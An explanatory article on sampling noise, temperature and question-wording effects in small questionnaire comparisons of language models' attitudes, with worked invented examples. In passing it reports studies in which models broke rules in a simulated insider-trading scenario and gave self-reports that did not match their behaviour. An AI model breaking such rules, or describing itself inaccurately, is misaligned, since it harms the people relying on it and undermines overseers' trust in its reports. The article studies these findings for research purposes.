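# Statistical power and sampling noise in small comparisons of AI models' attitudes

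## What a small comparison of model attitudes measures

In a comparison of model attitudes, researchers give the same questionnaire to two or more language models, the systems that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They score the answers and report that one model is more cautious, more left-leaning or more attached to honesty than another. Most of the questionnaires come from political quizzes, social surveys and personality tests for people, though some researchers now write their own items for models. Many of these studies are small. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its answers can change from run to run, and the gap between models can change with the choice of questions. Sampling noise is the part of a result that comes from which answers and questions a study happened to get. Statistical power is, roughly, a study's chance of detecting a real difference.

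### The usual study, step by step

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, followed the usual procedure and documented each step. They tested five models: three generations of OpenAI's GPT, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large. They used the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social axis. They sent each statement in a separate call, with no record of the earlier ones, so that one answer could not affect the next. The model had to reply with a single digit, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 3 for "strongly agree". They collected four answers to every statement at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's choice of the next word or word-piece is.

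The researchers used a table of weights to convert each digit into points on one of the axes. They averaged the points over the four answers, added up the averages over the 18 economic or 43 social statements (one statement counts for neither), and rescaled the sums. In English, Qwen-2.5 scored −6.28 on the economic axis and Mistral Large scored −4.87, where lower means further left, so Qwen-2.5 appears to be the more left-wing model.

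Research teams make different choices at each of these steps. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) covers 22 models with three runs per temperature. Its researchers tried several prompts and kept the one that produced the fewest refusals and the most valid answers. This is a sensible way to get data, but the prompt with the fewest refusals may not produce the models' typical answers. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the models answer on a five-point scale, and the researchers re-code some items so that a high score always indicates the same political leaning. Without that step, agreement with "taxes are too high" and agreement with "taxes are too low" would count towards the same view.

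Studies differ most in how many answers they collect per question. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tabulates 25 studies that gave surveys to language models. By a count of that table, ten appear to have taken a single answer per question, seven by sampling it at random and three by choosing the most likely token at each step. Five read the model's probabilities for the answer options directly, and four collected a hundred answers per question.

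In a small comparison of model attitudes, a *question* is one statement or item, however it is worded. A *wording* is one way of presenting the question, including the format, the answer labels and the order of the options. A *repeat* is a new answer from the same model to the same question in the same wording. The *attitude score* is the number used to represent a model's stated view, usually an average over questions.

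### An invented example

Suppose a researcher asks two models, A and B, to rate 12 statements about caution on a five-point scale, in one wording, with 5 repeats. All the numbers here are invented. Model A averages 3.9 and model B averages 3.5. The standard deviation of the answers, which measures how far a single answer typically lies from the average, is 1.0 for both models.

Is a gap of 0.4 large? That depends on its *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would have if the study were infinitely large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the textbook formulas. Each model gave 12 × 5 = 60 answers, and if all 60 count as independent, the sums are short:

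- standard error of each model's average: 1.0 / √60 ≈ 0.13
- standard error of the gap: √(0.13² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.18
- z, the gap in units of its standard error: 0.4 / 0.18 ≈ 2.2

A result is conventionally called *statistically significant* when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which corresponds to a P value below 0.05. Here the P value is about 0.03. The 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 0.04 to 0.76, so it excludes zero. By this standard, A is the more cautious model.

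*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of these terms are widespread, even among people with advanced training in statistics. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the P value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if *every* assumption behind the calculation were correct. Equality of the two models is only one of those assumptions, and the P value of 0.03 does not mean that there is a 3% chance that the models are equally cautious. Similarly, the 95% in a 95% confidence interval means that, over a long series of valid studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value, not that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

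*Power* is the chance that a study finds a statistically significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. If the true gap between A and B were 0.4, and 0.18 were the right standard error, a study like this one would reach significance about 59 times in 100. In the other 41, the researcher would find no significant difference and might well report that the models do not differ. That would also be a mistake, because a P value above 0.05 is compatible with gaps of many sizes as well as with no gap.

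Greenland and colleagues' insistence on "every assumption" matters here because the example relies on a doubtful one, that its 60 answers are independent. They come from only 12 questions, each asked five times. A model that strongly agrees with a statement once will probably agree with it again, so the fifth repeat adds much less information than a new question would. Miller warns that several answers to one question are not independent draws, and that a standard error calculated as if they were is wrong. The small P value may therefore reflect a real gap, the faulty assumption, or both.

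### These 12 questions, or the attitude behind them

Correcting the standard error requires first deciding what the claim is about. The claim could be only that model A agrees more than model B with these 12 statements, in this wording. A rerun would then use the same 12 statements, so only the models' repeated answers could vary. Ye (2026) makes this argument for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*. If the benchmark itself is the object of interest, the spread between easy and hard problems is not sampling noise, because a rerun would use the same problems.

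The claim could also be broader, covering not just the 12 statements but all the others that the researcher might have written about caution. Miller assumes that the questions are a random draw from an unseen, infinitely large population of questions. The choice of questions then adds noise that repeating the same questions does not reduce.

Suppose, in an extreme version of the invented example, that each model gave the same answer to a question all five times. The narrow claim then has no noise, because a rerun on these 12 statements would give the same gap of 0.4. For the wide claim, however, the study has effectively only 12 data points per model, and the standard error of the gap grows to √(1/12 + 1/12) ≈ 0.41, about the size of the gap. (Comparing the models question by question, instead of comparing their averages, may reduce that figure.) The pooled calculation's standard error of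 0.18 is therefore wrong for both claims.

Something close to this happened in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), in which Zhou, Wen and colleagues ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. On average, a model succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five on about 80% of the problems. The pooled interval for a model's score was roughly half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and roughly twice as wide as it should be for a claim about these 99. Programming answers are right or wrong, and the team used a single temperature, so there is no reason to expect the same factor of two from attitude questions. But whenever repeats of one question resemble each other, it follows from the arithmetic that the pooled interval for a single model's score will be too narrow for a claim about new questions and too wide for a claim about the questions asked.

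In guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. NIST lets evaluators choose which to measure but asks them to make that choice explicit.

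One objection to the wide reading is that questionnaire items are not drawn at random from a larger population. Levy Yeyati and colleagues resample the Political Compass statements to see how much a result depends on a few of them, but they do not treat the resulting intervals as ordinary sampling error because the quiz is a fixed set. Zhou and colleagues likewise call the imagined population of problems an idealisation. Both are right about that. But the narrow reading supports conclusions only about the statements tested, and headline claims are usually broader, as when "A is more cautious than B" also covers statements that the study never put to either model.

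The claim that Qwen-2.5 is further left than Mistral Large also implies that the order would hold if the quiz were worded differently. It held in English, but when Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the same models the official Spanish version, Mistral Large scored −6.59 on the economic axis and Qwen-2.5 stayed at −6.28, reversing their order by only 0.3 of a point.

### Reliability and validity

The discussion so far concerns *reliability*, which is whether the result would recur if someone repeated the study. *Validity* is whether a questionnaire answer reflects a disposition that also shows in the model's behavior outside questionnaires. Many researchers doubt that such answers do.

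Pikuliak (2024) argued early on, in *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models*, that a model produces an answer that suits the prompt, and that this answer may be weak evidence of its output in other contexts. In one example, ChatGPT was asked how far it agreed with "You regularly make new friends", on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 6 (strongly disagree). It answered 4, which the questionnaire would interpret as slightly introverted.

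Questions about friendship may not suit a chatbot. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested that objection by writing 300 items about things models actually do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the scores were extremely stable from run to run. Then 151 people rated samples of the same models' ordinary writing. The correlation between self-report and human rating (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none) averaged 0.09 over five traits, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For guardedness, the trait closest to caution, it was −0.14. The raters were not simply guessing, since their ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of AI judges. With only 25 models, the intervals for single traits are wide, and self-reported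 verbosity may have some predictive value (0.40, though that interval includes zero), but the small sample less easily explains the low average across traits.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found a similar result by turning questionnaire statements into requests for advice. All 25 models' self-ratings fell in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale. But in scenarios where people disagreed about the best course, most of the models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

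Questions about a specific task can sometimes predict a model's behaviour better than broad personality traits do. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) suspected that broad traits were a poor measure to use, since they predict specific behaviour only weakly even in people. They asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a particular task, such as a risky card game, and then set the task. When both steps took place in one conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), while the broad traits predicted almost nothing. Some of that correlation may be priming, because the model could still see its earlier answers when it did the task. In separate conversations, the correlation held for some behaviours but collapsed for sycophancy. An attitude survey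 is much more like the separate conversations, so these results give some support to using specific questions to predict specific behaviour, but little to using a general score for caution.

The distance is probably even greater for AI agents, which are models with tools that let them act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a short scenario with preset options has little in common with the long, cluttered stream of messages and files an agent works through, or with the range of actions open to it. They concede that the evidence is preliminary.

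Calculating sampling noise cannot settle this dispute. Contreras's self-reports were about as reliable as a questionnaire can get, yet they barely predicted the behaviour that people saw. A's lead over B could likewise recur in every rerun without predicting how either model treats a user. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite the standard rule from psychology that reliability is necessary for validity. By that rule, a gap that would not recur is no evidence of a disposition, even for someone who trusts questionnaires.

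## Sampling temperature and repeated answers

Asking the same questions again is the simplest check on whether a gap would recur. How much the answers change depends on how a model picks its words and on the temperature the researcher sets.

### From probabilities to an answer

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. When the prompt asks for a single digit from 1 to 5, most of the probability usually falls on those five digits, and the answer is a random draw among them.

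Temperature changes a model's probabilities before the model samples from them. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) give the rule in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. At temperature T, each probability p is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. At T = 1, the model samples from its original probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely answer, and higher ones make the probabilities more even. At T = 0, the model always takes the most likely token, which is called *greedy decoding*.

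Suppose that, for one of the 12 statements in the invented study, model A answers 4 ("agree") with probability 0.55 and model B does so with probability 0.45, and that both otherwise answer 2 ("disagree"). These probabilities are also invented.

| Temperature | A's chance of answering 4 | B's chance of answering 4 | A's average | B's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 3.05 | 2.95 | 0.1 |
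| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |

The two models barely differ, yet at temperature 0 their answers are half the scale apart, and repeating the question will give the same answers. If a slightly different wording raised B's chance of answering 4 from 0.45 to 0.51, the gap at temperature 0 would disappear, while the gap at temperature 1 would only shrink from 0.2 to 0.08.

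*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports the same pattern on the Political Compass. The researchers told models to play different personas and varied the temperature from 0 to 2. In the four largest models, the personas' average positions moved closer together as the temperature rose. At low temperatures, the models' uncertainty remained, showing up as greater sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

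Sampling at temperature 1 makes the answers noisy. A single answer in the example has a standard deviation of about 1, so with five repeats per model, the gap of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.63. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 200 answers per model to this one statement.

### How far repeats help

Few studies need that precision on one statement, because they average over many. Miller splits the noise in such an average into two parts. Suppose a study has n questions, drawn from a larger population, and K repeats of each. Then:

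variance of the average = (V_between + V_within / K) / n

V_between is the variance of the questions' long-run averages, and V_within is the typical variance among repeated answers to one question. Repeating questions reduces only the noise from V_within.

Miller works through a case with answers scored 0 or 1, in which the chance of a 1 is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. V_between is then 1/12 and V_within is 1/6, so the variance with one answer per question is 1/4. With K answers per question, the variance is (1 + 2/K)/3 times as large. Two answers per question remove a third of the variance, four remove half and six remove five ninths. No number of repeats removes more than two thirds. Going from six answers to a hundred removes only another tenth of the original variance and takes about 17 times as many calls.

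Miller therefore advises repeating each question until V_within / K is small compared with V_between. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, two or three repeats may be enough.

This ceiling applies to claims about a wider population of questions. For a claim about only these 12 statements, V_between drops out, and the remaining noise keeps shrinking as K grows, so a hundred repeats could be worth running.

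### Token probabilities instead of repeats

Repeated sampling is a slow way to estimate probabilities that the model has already computed. If the answer is a single token and the provider releases the probabilities, the researcher can calculate the mean answer from one call by multiplying each option's score by its probability and adding the results. For model A, this gives 4 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.45 = 3.1. Calculating the mean this way eliminates V_within, which in Miller's case reduces the variance by the full two thirds.

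The method gets harder when the model writes something before it answers, because the text differs from run to run. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, handle this by finding the token at which the model states its choice. They read the probabilities of all the options at that point, rescale them to add up to 1, and average over runs. They prove that averaging over all possible texts gives the same figure as counting choices over endlessly many runs, because the rescaled probability is exactly the chance that the model picks that option given the text so far. Each run contributes a fraction instead of a yes or no, so the estimate settles in fewer runs. In an experiment in which a model played shoppers facing different prices, the method needed about a twentieth of the computation. The proof requires temperature 1 and no filter on which tokens the model may draw.

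Reading answer probabilities will probably save fewer runs for models that reason at length. Once the text contains "so I would answer 4", the probability of a 4 is close to 1, so reading that probability gives almost no more information than recording the answer. The variation is then in the reasoning, and only more runs can average it out.

Reading the probabilities too early can also mislead. Libovický cites Wang and colleagues (2024), who found that a chat model's first-token probabilities do not match the answer it goes on to write. If a response opens with "My answer is", for example, the first token does not show which answer will follow.

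### Turning the temperature down

Under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", Miller gives two reasons against setting the temperature to 0 to eliminate V_within, even though this seems to take less compute.

First, greedy decoding may only move the noise from V_within to V_between. In the uniform case, it turns every chance above one half into 1 and every chance below one half into 0. V_within falls to zero, but V_between triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of one sampled answer per question at temperature 1. The researcher gains no precision, and all of the noise is now between questions, where repeated answers cannot reduce it.

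The second reason is that the greedy average can be biased. Suppose that the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 instead. The true average is 2/3, but three quarters of the range lies above one half, so the greedy average is 3/4. V_between also grows about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. When two models are compared, any difference between their biases becomes part of the measured difference, and more repeats will not reveal it.

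Sun and Zhang give an example of the information greedy decoding discards. A price cut that raises a model's chance of choosing Pampers nappies from 0.49 to 0.51 changes its answer, but one that raises the chance from 0.01 to 0.49 does not.

Miller makes an exception for studies meant to learn about the model at the new temperature. If a company runs its chatbot at 0, then 0 is the right setting for a claim about that chatbot. Middle settings are a compromise. Levy Yeyati and colleagues chose 0.5 for their political quiz because repeats at 0 would have been practically identical, which would have made them useless for measuring variability. That is a good reason to avoid 0, but 0.5 still sharpens the answers, doubling the gap in the invented example.

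### Greedy and sampled answers to the World Values Survey

Libovický tested how much this matters on a real questionnaire. Four open models (LLaMA 3 8B, Mistral 7B, EuroLLM 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B) answered 143 questions in English, German and Czech. The questions were adapted from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values. Each run was one long conversation, so earlier answers could influence later ones. The models gave either only a number or some reasoning followed by a number (*chain-of-thought* prompting).

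He compared greedy decoding with nucleus sampling at temperature 0.7. Nucleus sampling draws only from the likeliest tokens, here those that together hold 90% of the probability. One of his measures was the mean-squared distance between the models' answers and human averages, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1. These are the distances from respondents in the United States:

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
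|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Greedy answers were further from the human averages in all eight comparisons. For scale, the distance between the American and British populations is 0.009, and the largest distance among the six countries he considered is 0.069, between Germany and Iran. When he sampled its answers, Mistral with reasoning was about as close to Americans as one Western country is to another. Its greedy answers put it far outside the human range.

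For anyone comparing models, the change in their order matters more, because the decoding setting affected which model came closest to American opinion. When the models answered with bare numbers, Qwen was the closest of the four under greedy decoding and the furthest under sampling. When they answered with reasoning, Mistral moved from third to first.

Libovický also measured KL divergence, which compares the whole distribution of answers rather than just the average. Sampling brought the models closer to people on this measure in seven of the eight setups. The exception was LLaMA 3 with bare numbers, where the divergence rose from 1.71 to 2.99.

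Finally, he checked how many samples it took for LLaMA 3's results to settle. The mean-squared distance took about 100 samples to come within 0.005 of its final value, and KL divergence took several hundred. He recommends using at least 100 samples and chain-of-thought prompting.

That number does not apply directly to a comparison of attitude scores. The models were older and had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and the goal was to match a human population. Estimating a distribution takes more repeats than estimating an average, because the share of every rare answer also has to be right. If all 12 statements in the invented study were as evenly split as the one above, ten repeats of each would leave repeat noise of only about 0.09 in a model's attitude score.

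### How far temperature moves the average

On an ordered scale, temperature changes the average answer as well as the spread. Abels and colleagues explain that a high temperature spreads probability across the options and tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale, while a low one pulls it towards the most likely option. They used models to predict average survey answers in ten countries, and lowering the temperature made the predictions worse with every prompting method they tried. They calculated the averages directly from token probabilities, so sampling noise cannot explain the shift.

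Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) found a milder effect at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0 in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. They gave 193 World Values Survey questions to versions of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. When they told the model to answer as a member of some group, its distance from that group's real answers fell from 0.235 to 0.213 (out of a maximum of 1) as the temperature rose. Its answers to several questions collapsed onto a single option at low temperatures, and more of its answers were invalid at high temperatures.

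The largest shift comes from a test of behaviour in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), which put seven models through a simulated insider-trading scenario 300 times at each of 11 temperatures between 0 and 1. Changing only the temperature moved one model's violation rate by up to 48 percentage points. DeepSeek's and Qwen's rates rose about tenfold or more with temperature, while Mistral's model broke the rules consistently at every setting. The gap between Mistral's violation rate and DeepSeek's therefore depends heavily on the temperature.

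Other studies found almost no effect:

- In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), average scores on a scale from 1 to 4 moved by at most about 0.02 across three temperatures.
- *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes how Llama 3.3 70B ranked 15 countries. Its rankings at lower temperatures correlated at 0.976 or more with those at temperature 1. The largest drift, about half a place per country, came at temperature 0.
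- Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 11 models grade essays out of 1,000 points. Their average grades at 0 and at 0.7 differed by no more than 9 points.
- In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), raising the temperature mostly affected the format and length of the replies, and the ratings themselves stayed largely stable.

These results can be reconciled because the stable figures are mostly averages over many items, where an increase on one question can cancel a decrease on another. In Miller's uniform case the changes cancel exactly, and the average stays at one half. The insider-trading test is one scenario with a yes-or-no outcome, so nothing cancels. Temperature also has little effect on models that are nearly certain of their answers. A questionnaire of 12 statements probably falls in between, especially if the statements all lean the same way. Temperature alone is unlikely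 to explain a gap of 0.4 if its effect is as small as 0.02, but a researcher cannot know the size of the effect without trying a second setting.

### What temperature 0 leaves in place

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but repeated answers can still differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the cause to the way providers run their models. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, if a computer adds 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1.

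A provider's server processes many users' requests together in batches. Batch size changes with traffic, which can change the order in which numbers are added and slightly change the token probabilities. The same batch would give the same output every time, but a user cannot control who else is sending requests. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed does not prevent this variation, because the seed affects only the random draw.

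The lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab replaced the model's arithmetic routines with versions whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of the replacement routines took 42 seconds on a job that normally takes 26.

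Two measurements of token probabilities suggest which survey answers are likely to change between runs. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran small open models 50 times on each of four kinds of processor. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed, and nearly all the instability was in tokens with a probability between about 0.1 and 0.9. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the most likely token's probability typically varies by a few tenths of a percentage point in BF16, a common number format, and by less than a tenth of a point in the more precise FP16.

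A variation that small will not push an option's probability from 0.55 to below half, so at temperature 0 a one-digit answer should change only when two options are almost exactly tied. Longer outputs are more likely to differ between runs, since each extra token is another point where they can diverge. In Sunkavalli's essay grading, the sampling temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation among repeats, depending on the model. The rest remained at temperature 0, although one model became fully deterministic. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) also found that models repeating the same data analysis did not always reproduce their results at temperature 0.

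Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the effect of the wording either. *Clash of Languages* (2026) studied political slant in 11 models and found that, at temperature 0.7, variation among texts by the same model on the same topic in the same language made up 87% of the total variation. The share was still 87% for the five models rerun at temperature 0.

### Models with a fixed temperature

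Researchers cannot control the temperature of many recent models. Microsoft's documentation lists temperature as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a direct request to OpenAI that sets it returns an error. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model ignores the temperature setting without returning an error, so a researcher may not notice. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which collects these rules, tested the DeepSeek model by sending it the same problem twice with the temperature set to 0. The final answers matched, but the written derivations differed.

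Researchers comparing models now routinely find that they cannot set the temperature. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, repeated their measurements on ten models, nine of which offered no temperature control. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) committed in advance to temperature 0 for five models from five providers, but two of the providers' interfaces did not accept the setting, so those two models ran at their defaults.

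That was tolerable in their study, which compared two kinds of prompt within each model. In a comparison between models, it can create a gap. Suppose model A in the invented example runs at temperature 0 and always answers 4, while model B ignores the setting, runs at 1 and averages 2.9. The gap is 1.1, but it would be 0.2 with both models at temperature 1 and 2.0 with both at 0. Reporting "temperature 0 for all models" in the methods section would hide the problem.

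A provider may allow lower temperatures but discourage them. Google's guide for Gemini 3 recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may hurt performance on complex tasks. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) had already tested two Gemini 3 models on physics questions at 0.7, so it repeated the test at 1.0, with 30 answers per question. The gap between the two models shrank but did not close. Google had withdrawn one of the models in the meantime, and the repeat test used its successor, so part of the change may come from the new model rather than the temperature.

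Running every model at its provider's default temperature and averaging enough repeats avoids mixing greedy answers with sampled ones. It also gives answers closer to those most users of these interfaces will get. But the defaults may differ, and where a provider does not disclose its default, temperature accounts for an unmeasured part of the difference between the models.

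## Rewording and reformatting the question

The ranking of two models sampled at the same temperature can still reverse when a researcher asks the question differently. A model's answer can depend on the question's wording, the answer options and their order.

In 2024, it became a standard worry that rewording or reformatting a question could change a model's answer. Röttger and colleagues found a few models fairly inconsistent across paraphrases of a question, and between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of it (*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*). Researchers also cite *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, for the effects of answer order and labels. Moore, Deshpande and Yang were more optimistic in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024). Using about 8,000 questions, including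 paraphrases and translations, they found that models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, or more so, across paraphrases and across related questions on one topic. But chat models were less consistent on controversial topics, such as euthanasia, than on uncontroversial ones, such as national parks, and most attitude questionnaires ask about controversial topics.

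### What each change tests

Suppose one of the 12 statements in the invented study reads "An assistant should ask before it deletes a file", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A researcher could vary it in five ways:

| Change | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Before deleting a file, an assistant should check with the user" | Whether the answer depends on the particular words |
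| Answer format | A sentence instead of a number, or no neutral option | Whether the answer depends on the replies the model may give |
| Labels | A to E instead of 1 to 5 | Whether the model favours certain symbols |
| Option order | "Strongly agree" first instead of last | Whether the model favours certain positions |
| Language | The same statement in Spanish | Whether the result holds for users of another language, in this translation |

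Researchers who make two of these changes at once cannot separate their effects. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a check in which the researchers reworded a question about support for online posts and also reversed its five-point scale. After they converted the answers back to the original scale, the two versions differed by an average of 1.05 points per tweet and 0.81 points per news item. The new words, the reversed scale or both could be responsible. These averages use absolute differences, so a rise on one tweet and a fall on another do not cancel. The models' average scores may therefore have moved much less.

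### How often the answer changes

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested most of these changes separately. They took three sets of factual questions and three sets of opinion questions, including the Political Compass and the World Values Survey. They put every question to models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) in several variants, at temperature 0. Their measure of consistency is the share of a question's variants that produce its most common answer:

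consistency = variants with the most common answer / all variants with a valid answer

A score of 1 means that the answer never changed. The averages were 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions, with large differences between kinds of change:

| Change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 0.943 | 0.928 |
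| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Layout (spacing, separators, capitals) | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |

With paraphrased instructions, about one in nine opinion answers differed from the question's usual answer. Changing the layout without changing any words had a larger effect.

The figures for option order look too low. On factual questions, a model's consistency cannot be lower than its accuracy, because all its correct answers agree. If Kamal and colleagues compared the content of the answers, their models got at most 48.5% of the shuffled factual questions right. Recent models from these families, apart from the smallest, usually do better than that on MMLU and ARC, two of the three factual sets.

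A more likely explanation is that the researchers compared the letters of the answers rather than their content. They say they mapped substituted labels back to the original options, but for shuffled options they mention only tracking the correct answer, which opinion questions don't have. Suppose they used four orders of four options: the original, its reverse, a rotation by one place, and a swap of the first two. A model that always chose the same content would then give the same letter in exactly two of the four orders, whichever option it preferred. Its consistency would be 0.5, close to the published 0.485, while a model that always answered "A" would score 1. The measure would therefore give lower scores to models that ignored the order of the options.

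The published description does not make clear which method was used, so 0.328 is poor evidence that option order matters more than anything else. The option-order row also lowers the overall averages, which are simple means of the seven rows. Without it, they rise to 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for opinion questions. Opinion answers are still less stable, by about five percentage points instead of six. One of the paper's tables of significance tests also needs checking, because its results for the six question sets are identical to those the appendix gives for Gemma alone.

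Even a sound consistency score is not enough to compare models' attitudes. It treats a change from "agree" to "strongly agree" the same as a change from "agree" to "strongly disagree", and it does not show whether rewording a question shifts two models' answers in the same direction.

### Option order and labels

Researchers who did convert the answers back have found order effects ranging from negligible to very large. Williams and colleagues reversed the response scale in half of their samples from Phi-3 and found that the average answer to an item moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale, twice the gap between the invented models A and B. They suggest that the effect may be so strong partly because the model is small. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), reordering four options had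 a systematic but modest effect on Gemma 12B, whose distance from human answers stayed between 0.267 and 0.285.

Newer models seem less sensitive to the order of the options. In a check in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), several recent models answered each question 33 times, 12 of them with the options flipped. Placing an option first raised its share of the answers by only 2.1 percentage points, and for 83% of model-question pairs, all 33 answers were the same. GPT-5 mini was an exception in later tests. It favoured the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its view freely, and the last by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. A single fixed adjustment could not correct for this, because the direction of the bias depends on the answer format.

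An apparent preference for the first option may be a preference for the letter A. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment that separated the effects of position and label. Moving the labels to different positions barely changed how unevenly the models chose among the options. Removing the labels cut one measure of this unevenness from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5, and from 28.7 to 13.7 for a Falcon model. Labels therefore seem to have mattered more than positions in those older models, though according to the same review, researchers still disagree about the direction of the bias.

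The usual remedy is to balance the labels and orders. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) provides a good example. For some of its questions, A stood for the first answer in half of the trials and for the second in the other half. The researchers converted each letter back to the answer it stood for before pooling the results, and they also kept the results for each labeling separate to check for label effects.

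That last step matters because balancing can make a strong bias look like a moderate opinion. A model that always picks the first option would score 1 in one order and 5 in the other, so its balanced average would be 3, the same as that of a model that is neutral every time.

### Answer format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large at temperature 0. They reversed the scale, which changed both the order of the options and the number attached to each. Separately, they compared replies given as a number with replies given as the full text of an option. Both changes altered the answers of all five models. The effects were often larger than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data, which was 0.114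 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 0.46 of a point on a five-point scale, so a change of format could easily have as large an effect as the lead of model A over model B.

Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices between two outcomes and reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that answer in every comparison, so all 11 countries received the same score.

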